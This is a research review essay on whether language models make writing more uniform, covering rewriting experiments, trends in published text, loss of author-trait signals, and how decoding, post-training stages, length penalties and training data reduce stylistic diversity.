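Researchers can report variation in length separately, then repeat the other comparisons on passages of equal length. For sentence-level features such as dependency depth, they also need to compare sentences of equal length. If the conclusion holds in both checks, differences in length don't explain it. For a combined score, readers also need to know how the researchers scaled the features, which texts they used to calculate the standard deviations, and whether a few extreme texts or a group of overlapping features produce the result.

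The prompt can affect the results as much as the measure does. Toney and colleagues found that most of the papers they reviewed had not examined how their results changed with the prompt, and that too few had compared several models. The newest models in those papers were from 2024, but the larger survey by Terčon and Dobrovoljc found the same weakness in most studies.

Finally, other researchers need to be able to repeat the counts. *The Multi-Feature Tagger of English (MFTE)*, which presents a program for counting grammatical features, points out that few people can reproduce results that depend on private software. Biber's original program is not public, but he published detailed descriptions of how it identifies each feature. Zanotto and Aroyehun released the code for their 2025 study, so anyone with the texts can recalculate the distances with and without standardization and find out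 how much of the human lead comes from length.

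## Does rewriting by a model make human texts more alike?

When a model rewrites texts by many people, the new versions usually differ from one another less than the originals did. The drop in variation is often modest, and in some experiments it doesn't occur. It is less certain that published writing has become more uniform because people use models.

Rewriting is a strong test because each text can be compared with its own rewrite. When researchers instead compare many authors with a single model, the authors' greater variety may simply reflect differences between people. With rewriting, the authors and subjects stay the same, so if the rewrites vary less than the originals, the rewriting is the cause. The test also resembles a common use of chatbots, asking for a more polished version of a draft.

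### A thousand texts before and after

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, report three studies of seven datasets with more than 880,000 texts. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version in August 2026. About 778,000 of the texts belong to an analysis of how published writing changed over time. The main rewriting experiment used only 1,000 scientific abstracts from arXiv and 1,000 stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, all from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote them when given neutral requests such as "Rephrase the following text".

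The researchers then gave each text a "writing complexity" score, the average of five features: type-token ratio, words that occur only once, entropy, Simpson's index and average dependency length. Four of these measure vocabulary and only the last measures syntax, so the score depends little on how elaborate the sentences are.

Sourati and colleagues compared the variation in the two sets of scores using *Levene's test*, which measures how far each score lies from the median of its set, then compares the average distances. Suppose four originals score 1, 3, 7 and 9, and their rewrites score 4, 5, 5 and 6. Both sets have a median of 5. The originals are 4, 2, 2 and 4 points from the median, an average of 3, while the rewrites are 1, 0, 0 and 1 points from it, an average of 0.5. The test statistic, F, is the variation between the two averages divided by the variation of the distances within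 each set. Here F is 15, and chance alone would produce a value at least that high about 0.8% of the time.

The table shows how much the variance of the scores changed, calculated from the published variances:

| Model and request | Scientific abstracts | Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −21% | −16% (not significant) |
| Gemini Pro, improve syntax and grammar | −18% | −24% |
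| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5, improve syntax and grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3, rephrase | −29% | −51% |
| Llama 3, improve syntax and grammar | +23% (not significant) | −24% |

The journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives the reduction as 21% to 50% and doesn't mention the exceptions. In one exception, Llama 3 made the abstracts more varied. This increase isn't significant under Levene's test, but it is under the study's second check, which repeatedly resamples the texts.

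These percentages also make the change sound larger than it is, because variance is in squared units. A 25% fall in variance corresponds to a 13% fall in standard deviation, and a 50% fall corresponds to a 29% fall.

The researchers repeated the experiment on four other collections: student essays, Facebook posts, speeches in the US Congress, and people's reactions to news stories. Across all six collections, three models and two requests, variance fell in 30 of 36 comparisons, and 23 of these falls were significant. The largest falls, up to 58%, were in the speeches. None of the changes in the reactions to news stories was significant, although one was a fall of 35%, probably because only 57 people wrote them, too few for the test to detect even a fairly large change. For the student essays, GPT-3.5 left the variance practically unchanged with both requests.

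Rewording the request rarely changed the direction of the result. GPT-3.5 also rewrote the abstracts and stories in response to ten other requests, such as to make them clearer or more formal. Across all twelve requests, variance fell in 23 of 24 comparisons and stayed the same in the other.

Text length may explain part of the effect. Most of the vocabulary features change with length, so if the models shortened long texts more than short ones, the scores would move closer together even if the style stayed as varied. Repeating the analysis on passages of equal length would settle this. The study also has no human editor for comparison. One person editing all 1,000 stories would probably make them more alike too, and nobody knows whether the models do so to a greater degree.

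### Newer models and more features

van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, ran a similar experiment with more recent models. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 300 personal stories, which came from oral histories, Reddit posts and written recollections and averaged 244 words. Each model responded to three requests: to improve the story, to rewrite it, or to improve it while preserving the author's voice.

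When asked to improve the stories, the models raised the average MTLD, a measure of vocabulary diversity within a text, by 53%. This agrees with other findings that recent models repeat words less than people do. But the stories became more alike. Claude's versions varied less than the originals on 78% of 58 stylistic features, Gemini's on 74% and GPT-5.4's on 60%. Random changes would lower about half of the variances, so the evidence for GPT-5.4 is fairly weak. In Claude's versions, the median fall in variance was 26%, and the average distance of a story from the center of the collection fell by 9%.

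Rewriting made the oral histories and the written recollections more alike because the texts furthest from the models' usual style changed the most. For example, it removed many contractions from the oral histories, which were transcripts of speech, but had little effect on contractions in the written recollections, which were already formal.

### People revise in different directions

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares revisions by models with revisions by people, using essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students wrote in 2021. Each student wrote a first draft, received comments on it from an expert, and then wrote a second draft. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku received the same first drafts and comments and wrote their own second drafts.

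The researchers converted every draft into an embedding, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, and drew an arrow from each first draft to its revision. The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions, but the models' were longer and pointed mostly the same way, into a region that contained no human essays. The models also changed the wording much more. In a general revision, they cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, while the students changed the frequency of most parts of speech by less than 5%.

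Abdulhai and colleagues report that this happened even when they asked only for minimal edits or grammar corrections. The appendix shows that these conditions were less strict than they sound. The "minimal" prompt told the model to "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count". The grammar prompt asked only for grammar corrections, but it came with the expert's comments, many of them about content. Without the comments, the effect was much smaller. By one measure, the meaning of the essays shifted by 0.012 for Gemini and 0.013 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.033 and 0.042 with the comments. Even so, the students changed their essays less than the models did, although they had the same comments and were free to change anything.

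Texts can all shift in the same direction without becoming more alike. If a model moves three essays from positions 1, 5 and 9 on some scale to 11, 15 and 19, they are as far apart as before. They become more alike only if they move by different amounts, for example to 14, 15 and 16. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the revised essays were also less diverse, but they base this mainly on plots. The variance tests by Sourati and colleagues and by van Nuenen are stronger evidence on this point.

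The studies also disagree about whether rewriting preserves meaning. Sourati and colleagues found that 87% of rewrites had a semantic similarity above 0.95 to the original. Abdulhai and colleagues argue that models often change a writer's claims. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons". When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the point. Both findings can be true, because essays that share a topic and most of their arguments will have similar embeddings even if they reach different conclusions.

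### Has published writing become more uniform?

The experiments show what rewriting does to a text, but not how much published writing has changed as a result. To study this, Sourati and colleagues tracked the monthly variance of the same five features from January 2018 in three collections: 318,490 stories from WritingPrompts, 379,583 local news articles from the website Patch, and 80,238 arXiv abstracts on language technology and computer vision. The news articles end in November 2023 and the other two collections a year later.

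They fitted a model that allows the trend to change in two ways when ChatGPT came out, through a sudden jump and through a new slope:

variance = starting level + trend + jump at launch + change in trend after launch

In all three collections, the trend turned downwards or became steeper after the launch, although the result for news was only just significant (p = 0.049). Only news showed a significant sudden change at the launch, a sharp drop. New software takes time to spread, so this drop may have another cause, such as a change in the kinds of article that Patch published.

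The variance of the abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT existed, and it fell almost three times as fast afterwards. *Is AI making everyone's writing the same?* (Newcomb, 2026), an article from the University of Southern California, reports that the narrowing was "first noticeable in November 2022", which isn't true of the abstracts.

The researchers then used a *Granger test*, which checks whether past values of one series help to predict another series better than that series' own past does alone. They estimated the share of model-written texts each month with a detector called Binoculars. This share helped to predict the later variance of abstracts and Reddit stories, but not of news. The Reddit result is fragile because the test used 20 months of history for each series, which required estimating 41 quantities from 62 usable months. Even a solid result would show only that one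 change tends to come before another, since a third factor could drive both.

Earlier writing tools are one such factor. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained programs to guess an author's native language from an English abstract, choosing between eight groups that included American and British English. They tested the programs on 1,200 abstracts about language technology:

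| Period | Accuracy, first program | Accuracy, second program |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2015 | 73% | 72% |
| 2016–2022 | 65% | 63% |
| 2023–2025 | 63% | 59% |

Most of the decline came before ChatGPT, and the later drop was not statistically significant for either program. Utami and Sasano suggest that machine translation, which became much better around 2016, was already removing traces of authors' native languages. They add that topics changed over these years, far more papers appeared, and people had more contact with English. These factors could also have contributed to the later fall in variance that Sourati and colleagues found.

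The variance on Reddit had no significant trend before the launch, so there is no comparable evidence of an earlier decline there. But a forum's posters and rules change over time. A model may also have written some of the later stories entirely, rather than polishing people's drafts, and Binoculars is best at detecting fully model-written text. Following the same authors from before 2022 to the present would help separate these explanations.

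Utami and Sasano also had three models rewrite the abstracts, and found that rewriting hid the author's native language more than changes in human writing over time had. For abstracts from before 2016, rewriting lowered the programs' scores by 0.15 to 0.35, while the scores for unaltered abstracts fell by about 0.11 between the first period and the last. This suggests that rewriting could make published research considerably more uniform if most authors used it on whole texts. Many now probably use it on a few sentences or not at all.

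Uniformity may also depend on how many different models people use. Abstracts by Chinese authors were about as easy to identify in the last period as in the first. Utami and Sasano speculate that this is because many of these authors use Chinese models, which may edit English differently from American ones.

### What a text reveals about its writer

In their second study, Sourati and colleagues tested whether rewriting makes it harder to infer things about the writer. They used the speeches, essays, Facebook posts and reactions to news, whose authors' personal traits were known from records or questionnaires. They trained programs to predict the traits from the original texts, then applied the same programs to the rewritten versions. The scores below combine missed cases and false alarms, and 1 would be perfect. The last column shows how much of the programs' advantage over guessing disappeared:

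| Trait | Original | Rewritten | Guessing | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

The programs weren't much better than guessing to begin with, so an average loss of six percentage points is substantial. After rewriting, they also more often misclassified authors as older, male, Democratic, less empathetic or more concerned with morality.

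The programs were trained only on original texts, so some of the loss may come from unfamiliar wording. The table may therefore overstate how much information rewriting destroys, since a program trained on rewritten texts might detect clues that these programs missed.

The third study looked for known individual clues to personal traits, such as the link between extraversion and pronouns. Sourati and colleagues report that many of these links disappeared after rewriting, but some of them hardly changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns lost statistical significance, but it was already tiny and fell only from 0.064 to 0.055. The link between negative emotion words and neuroticism survived, with a correlation of 0.190 before rewriting and 0.199 after. The evidence that rewriting hides personal traits in general is therefore stronger than the evidence that it erases any particular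 clue.

### Can people keep their own style?

In van Nuenen's experiment, asking models to preserve the writer's voice reduced the average stylistic change by 32%, but the variation between texts still fell. The request worked better at limiting what the models tend to add, such as emotional words, than at preserving what they tend to remove, such as "I" and "my".

Editing a model's draft by hand restores only part of the variety of human writing. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited model drafts to match their own style, which made the drafts considerably more diverse. But a participant's edited texts were still closer in style to other participants' edited texts than to what that participant had written alone.

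Using a model for advice may not make texts more alike. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. About half of the 55 used it little or not at all to write, and their essays varied as much in content as those of people without access. The essays of those who relied on it heavily formed a tight cluster. Compared with people without access, heavy users also took a neutral position 69% more often and felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the result.

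The researchers assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let a model write for them, which would explain some of the neutral essays.

### What uniform writing would cost, and whom it could help

Sourati and colleagues argue that variation in language carries useful information. Psychologists look for signs of depression or cognitive decline in how people write, and these signs could become harder to detect if a model has edited the text. Employers might favor applicants whose writing matches a model's style over those who write distinctively. Regional and cultural varieties could also fade. In Utami and Sasano's experiment, one program recognized 56% of British abstracts from before 2016 as British, but only 11% after GPT-4o rewrote them, and it labeled more texts as American.

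The researchers also warn of effects on thought. Morteza Dehghani, the senior author, says in Newcomb's article that a loss of linguistic variation "threatens to narrow the very ways we justify and reason through ideas". The same group argues in a separate article, described by USC Dornsife, that using the same models makes people's perspectives and reasoning more alike. The rewriting experiment can't support this claim, because it measured style in texts whose content people had already worked out. The neutral essays about money are more relevant, as is the finding by Abdulhai and colleagues that models' peer reviews are based on different criteria from human ones. In a comparison of 18,000 reviews of machine learning papers, the models' reviews were more than twice as likely to include comments on reproducibility, while people commented more on clarity. If many reviewers relied on the same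 model, they could all overlook the same weaknesses.

Some of the variation that rewriting removes is a burden to the writers. Reviewers may judge scientists who write in a second language on their English as well as their research, and hiding the traces of their first language could make the judgment fairer. These scientists appear to want this help. Utami and Sasano cite a 2025 study by Lin and Zhu that found significantly more model-assisted writing among non-native English speakers than among native ones.

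Readers might benefit too, since a familiar style can be quicker to read, but the evidence is mixed. In Liu and colleagues' study of summaries, readers found those by two leading models more coherent than those by humans. Clark and colleagues, however, found that recent models overuse constructions that slow readers down. None of the rewriting studies tested whether people understand a set of texts better when the texts are more uniform in style.

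Hiding personal traits can also protect people. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that the clues they studied could be used for surveillance or discrimination. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) presents SEAMS, a rewriting method meant to make students harder to identify from their posts while keeping some of their style. In a test, 24 college and graduate students judged its rewrites closer to the original author's style than those of three other methods, though they agreed with one another only moderately.

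## What makes model text uniform?

Much of the uniformity seems to come from the training that turns a base model into a chat model. Researchers can test this directly by comparing versions of one model before and after each stage of that training. The decoding method greatly affected how varied the text of older base models was, but it has much less effect on chat models. Pressure to write briefly can also make a model's grammar more uniform, though the experiment that showed this used a very small model.

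### Decoding

Greedy decoding often traps a base model in a loop, because each repetition makes the same phrase more probable. Sampling can break the loop by sometimes picking a less probable word. A *repetition penalty* lowers the score of every word already in the text, which makes new words more likely to be chosen.

These settings can change a text's type-token ratio enormously. In the 2025 study by Zanotto and Aroyehun, human texts averaged 0.64, while the models ranged from 0.10 to 1.00:

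| Model | Greedy | Greedy with penalty | Sampling | Sampling with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Mistral base | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| MPT base | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Chat | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| MPT Chat | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4 | 0.60 | | 0.65 | |

Sampling raises GPT-2's ratio almost sixfold but has little effect on the chat models, which rarely get stuck in loops. It also does little to vary chat models' answers across different prompts. The published standard errors imply that the length of GPT-4's texts has a standard deviation of 90 words with greedy decoding and 94 with sampling, compared with 110 and 111 for ChatGPT.

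Sampling also depends on the temperature, T. The program raises each word's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 80% and another 20%. The second word's probability falls to 0.1% at a temperature of 0.2 and stays at 20% at a temperature of 1. If the original probabilities are 99% and 1%, the second word's probability is practically zero at a temperature of 0.2 and 1% at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature within this range therefore adds little variety when the model is already nearly certain of each word.

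Thennal and Hatzel found this pattern in three versions of a small OLMo model. They measured how often a story was closer to another story by the same version than to one by a different writer. For the version trained only on example answers, this share fell from 99.2% to 76.9% as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1. It hardly changed for the two versions with further training. *Top-p*, a setting that excludes the least probable words, had no consistent effect on any version. The comparisons were made by a program whose judgments matched those of human annotators only 77% of the time, but the drop for the version trained only on example answers is large.

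### Training a model to answer

Developers usually train a base model further in up to three stages. *Supervised fine-tuning* teaches it to reproduce example answers. *Preference tuning* uses pairs of answers, making the better answer in each pair more probable and the worse one less probable. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers and a program rewards the good ones, such as correct solutions to a math problem.

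In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 differed from human writing more than the base versions did, in both vocabulary and grammar. The tuned versions overused words like "unease" and "palpable", while some of the words the base versions overused were accidents. The smaller base version used "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because it repeated the name 308 times in one text. The base and tuned versions share the same pretraining data, so that data alone can't explain the difference.

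The Llama result and Zanotto and Aroyehun's finding that chat models varied more in style than the non-chat versions of the same models can both be true, because the Llama result is about averages. A model's writing can become less like people's on average while its texts become more varied.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, measured both properties with StyleDistance, the same style embeddings that Zanotto and Aroyehun used. They gave four versions of OLMo 32B the openings of 3,023 *New Yorker* stories, 230 stories from writing workshops and 100 from a self-publishing website. Each version wrote five continuations of every opening. These are the results for the *New Yorker* stories:

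| Version of the model | Distance from human texts (MMD²) | Variance (people = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.25 | 6.03 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| After preference tuning | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The base model's writing was closest to human writing overall, but its style varied six times as much. Its texts covered such a wide range of styles that some overlapped with human writing. Further training reduced the variance to about half the human level and made the texts less similar to human writing.

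The two studies also disagree about spread, so the distinction between average and spread doesn't resolve the conflict. One possible reason is that Zanotto and Aroyehun combined eight domains. A chat model that writes a recipe very differently from a poem could have a large spread overall but little within either domain. Their measure can also be low for a base model whose texts are all about equally far from the center. The age of their models, which date from 2019 to 2023, may also contribute. Calculating the variance within each of their domains would show whether the first two explanations are right.

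Li and colleagues' results also address the objection that one model can't be expected to vary as much as thousands of writers. Without using any human texts, they measured the variance among the five continuations of each opening. It fell to 83% of the base model's after supervised fine-tuning and to between 37% and 43% after the later stages. Only the base model continued the text without being instructed to, so this difference in format could explain part of the first drop, but not the later ones.

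Training also reduced the differences between kinds of fiction. Human *New Yorker* stories differed strongly in style from the other two collections, with an MMD² of up to 0.61, while the final model's continuations of the three kinds of story differed by at most 0.01. Its *New Yorker* continuations were emotionally flatter than the originals. About 20% of sentences in the human stories expressed conflict, compared with 47% in the base model's continuations and 7.5% in the final model's.

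Much of this evidence comes from the OLMo family, whose developers publish intermediate versions and training data. Li and colleagues also compared base and tuned versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. Tuning reduced conflict and surprise in all three, but its effect on stylistic variety was less consistent.

### When the variety disappears

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared three ways of training the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo base model. Each version answered prompts from 15 tasks, including summaries, stories and math problems, 16 times per prompt. The researchers then measured the average distance in meaning between its answers. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity each stage added or removed, in percentage points:

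| Training | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | | | −7 | 93% |

Think learned from about 2.3 million worked answers from just two other models. Instruct started from the fine-tuned version of Think and then learned from 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. This second round of training restored a median of 40% of the diversity that Think had lost. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore raise or lower diversity, depending on the examples and the model's starting point.

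Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's larger loss to its narrow sources. That is plausible, but the two sets of examples also differed in other ways. For instance, only Think's contained long chains of reasoning. When the researchers made Think answer directly, its diversity barely changed, so they ruled out the possibility that writing out its reasoning makes its answers alike.

Think's stories varied less in meaning than the base model's, but more in wording. The distance in meaning fell from 0.54 for the base model to 0.20 for Think, while a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. This may help explain why recent models score well on vocabulary within a text even though their stories resemble one another. However, the base model ran at a lower temperature than its developers recommend, so it may have repeated itself unusually often, which would exaggerate the rise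 in distinct sequences.

The training also made the stories better, as judged by GPT-4.1 Mini, which chose the stories by Think and Instruct over the base model's more than 97% of the time. The version trained with reinforcement learning alone kept almost all of its story diversity but won only about half of its comparisons.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that variety among bad answers is useless, so a fair measure should take quality into account. For a pair of stories, their score is:

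quality of the first × quality of the second × (1 − similarity)

One measure of diversity combines a judge model's ratings of quality and similarity, each from 0 to 1. Two poor but very different stories, with a quality of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.2, get a diversity score of 0.07. Two good but similar stories, with a quality of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.6, get 0.26. By this measure, preference-tuned models produced more diverse stories and computer programs than base models and models with only supervised fine-tuning.

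This measure is useful for someone who wants several good ideas from one model. But it can rise when quality improves even if the texts become more alike, so a higher score doesn't show that tuning leaves variety intact. Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models produced less varied programs when only working programs were counted. These models scored higher overall because far more of their programs worked.

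### Pressure to be brief

Clark and colleagues suggest another cause for some habits of recent models, such as leaving out "that" in "the book the teacher bought". Reinforcement learning often rewards a correct answer whether or not a person would find it easy to read. If it also penalizes long answers, the model may learn to compress its language. In their second experiment, they tested whether a length penalty would have this effect.

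They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small chat model from 2024, to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. For example, the description might name a giver, a gift and a recipient. The model could express each event in two ways:

| Construction | Shorter form | Longer form |
|---|---|---|
| Giving | "gave his wife a gift" | "gave a gift to his wife" |
| Relative clause | "the book the professor wrote" | "the book that the professor wrote" |
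| Clause after a verb | "knew the answer was wrong" | "knew that the answer was wrong" |
| Control (equal length) | "picked up the book" | "picked the book up" |

Both forms counted as correct. The reward for each sentence was:

reward = 1 if the sentence is correct, otherwise 0 − penalty × number of tokens

The penalty was 0, 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1 per token. Half of the runs also included a *KL term*, a second penalty that keeps the model's probabilities close to their original values. Clark and colleagues trained the model three times with each combination, for a total of 24 runs.

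In theory, the effect of the length penalty depends on its size relative to the strength of the KL term:

new odds of the shorter form = old odds × exp(penalty × tokens saved / strength of the KL term)

Clark and colleagues set the strength of the KL term to 0.04. If the model originally used both forms equally often and the shorter one saves one token, a penalty of 0.01 per token should raise the shorter form's share from 50% to 56%, and a penalty of 0.1 should raise it to 92%. Without the KL term, even a small penalty can eventually eliminate the longer form.

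With the KL term, the model used the shorter forms gradually more often as the length penalty increased. Without the KL term, the model left out "that" more than 98% of the time in both trained constructions under every length penalty. With neither a length penalty nor a KL term, its preference for the shorter form varied from 0% to 100% between runs, so training alone didn't consistently favor that form.

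People include or leave out the optional "that" depending on context, and they are more likely to include it when the words after it are hard to predict. A model that almost always leaves it out lacks this variation, so its writing is more uniform.

The model also came to favor leaving out "that" after "sure" and "so", constructions that were not in the training examples. The effect was weak in four less closely related constructions. Only the possessive changed, from "the roof of the old house" towards "the old house's roof", and only without the KL term. The model didn't turn more passives into actives or shorten "in order to" to "to", and it already nearly always wrote "all the cookies" rather than "all of the cookies".

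The experiment shows that a length penalty can produce this kind of uniformity without any instruction to write concisely. It doesn't show that this happened in commercial models, which are far larger and go through many kinds of training. Clark and colleagues couldn't observe that training, and they note that learning from human ratings has tended to reward longer answers. The experiment also didn't test whether brevity leads to odd phrases such as "the deadline bites". A more direct test would be to train two versions of a large model on math or programming, one with a length penalty and one without, and compare their ordinary prose.

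### A few thousand stories

Training data could make model text uniform if models simply repeated whatever was common in it. Hamilton and Mimno argue that this doesn't explain why so many model stories feature Elias, Elara and a lighthouse. They counted these words in OLMo 3's training data, which is public. The table gives occurrences per million words:

| Word | OLMo's stories | Published novels | Fiction in the original training data | Stories in the later training data |
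|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 893 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 6,626 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 1,959 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

OLMo wrote "lighthouse" almost 200 times as often as the word appeared in the stories used in its later training. Only about 3,050 of those 78,958 stories contained any of the 11 words that Hamilton and Mimno tracked, but the share rose from 3% in supervised fine-tuning to 8% in preference tuning and 10.9% in reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that a small amount of data can have a disproportionate effect when developers use it in these later stages.

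The formula from the brevity experiment applies to any reward, so it can show how this could happen. Suppose a model sets 4% of its stories in a lighthouse. With a KL term of 0.04, training that rewards those stories by an average of just 0.13 points more than others would raise their share to 52%. This example is hypothetical, since nobody has measured such an advantage.

Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the later training stories. A lighthouse keeper would be a safe alternative. Two gaps in the evidence make this hard to judge. In the preference-tuning data, they counted only the preferred answers, but a model learns from how these differ from the rejected ones. They also compared stories written from bare requests with training stories written from all kinds of requests. If lighthouses are common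 in the training answers to "write a story", the model may be copying more directly than the overall rate suggests. Retraining OLMo without the 3,050 stories would test whether those stories are the cause.

### Learning from other models

Zanotto and Aroyehun suggest that newer models vary little because they learned from model-generated text. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shumailov and colleagues in which repeated training on generated text made rare material gradually disappear. Each new model learns from a sample of the previous model's output, and that sample may lack rare words or ideas. But developers mix generated text with human text and discard poor examples, so the effect may be much weaker in practice.

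Two other results suggest that the source of the training text matters more than whether a model wrote it. Training on examples that included text by several GPT models partly restored Instruct's diversity. In the study by Nieth and colleagues, the Qwen models and Apertus came closest to human writing, although the Qwen models were trained partly on other models' output and Apertus was not. But these models differ in many other ways, and closeness to human writing isn't the same as variety. To isolate the effect of the source, researchers would need to train separate copies of the same model on human text, on text by one model and on text by several.

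### Can models regain their variety?

Changing the prompt helps only a little. Nieth and colleagues added human examples to their prompts, but this usually made little difference, and more examples weren't always better. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote conversations, one example worked better than two or three.

Thennal and Hatzel had several models take turns writing stories from the same prompt. Each model saw all the earlier stories and had to write something as different from them as possible. A model's own stories became less alike, but stories by different models were still much closer to one another than to human stories. The researchers didn't test decoding methods designed to avoid repeating earlier stories.

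Changing the training looks more promising. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes how developers choose the pairs of answers for preference tuning. The usual method pairs a good answer with a bad one. The new method also requires the good answer to be rare and the bad one to be common, so the model learns to favor unusual answers only if they are also good. If nine of ten good stories are about lighthouses and one is about a tax office, the tax office story becomes the preferred example. Story diversity rose by 74.6% compared with standard training, at similar quality.

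That is a large gain, but from a low starting point. In Karouzos and colleagues' experiment, the fully trained models kept 34% to 38% of the base model's diversity. With the same percentage increase, they would keep about 60% to 66%. This is only a rough estimate because the studies used different models and measures.

Other researchers change the training objective by adding a reward for answers that differ from the rest. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that this approach and choosing rarer pairs both increase diversity with little loss of quality. A third approach switches between a base model and a tuned one while generating text. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) uses two such models to produce training examples with the more inventive passages marked, so that a single model can learn when to be less predictable.

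These methods make a model's answers differ from one another, but not necessarily in the ways human texts do. Fine-tuning on human writing might come closer, but the examples would need to be varied, since a model trained on one magazine could just learn its house style. For future work, Nieth and colleagues suggest training models to reduce the MMD between their texts and human texts of the same register, which would discourage a model from producing the same typical text every time.
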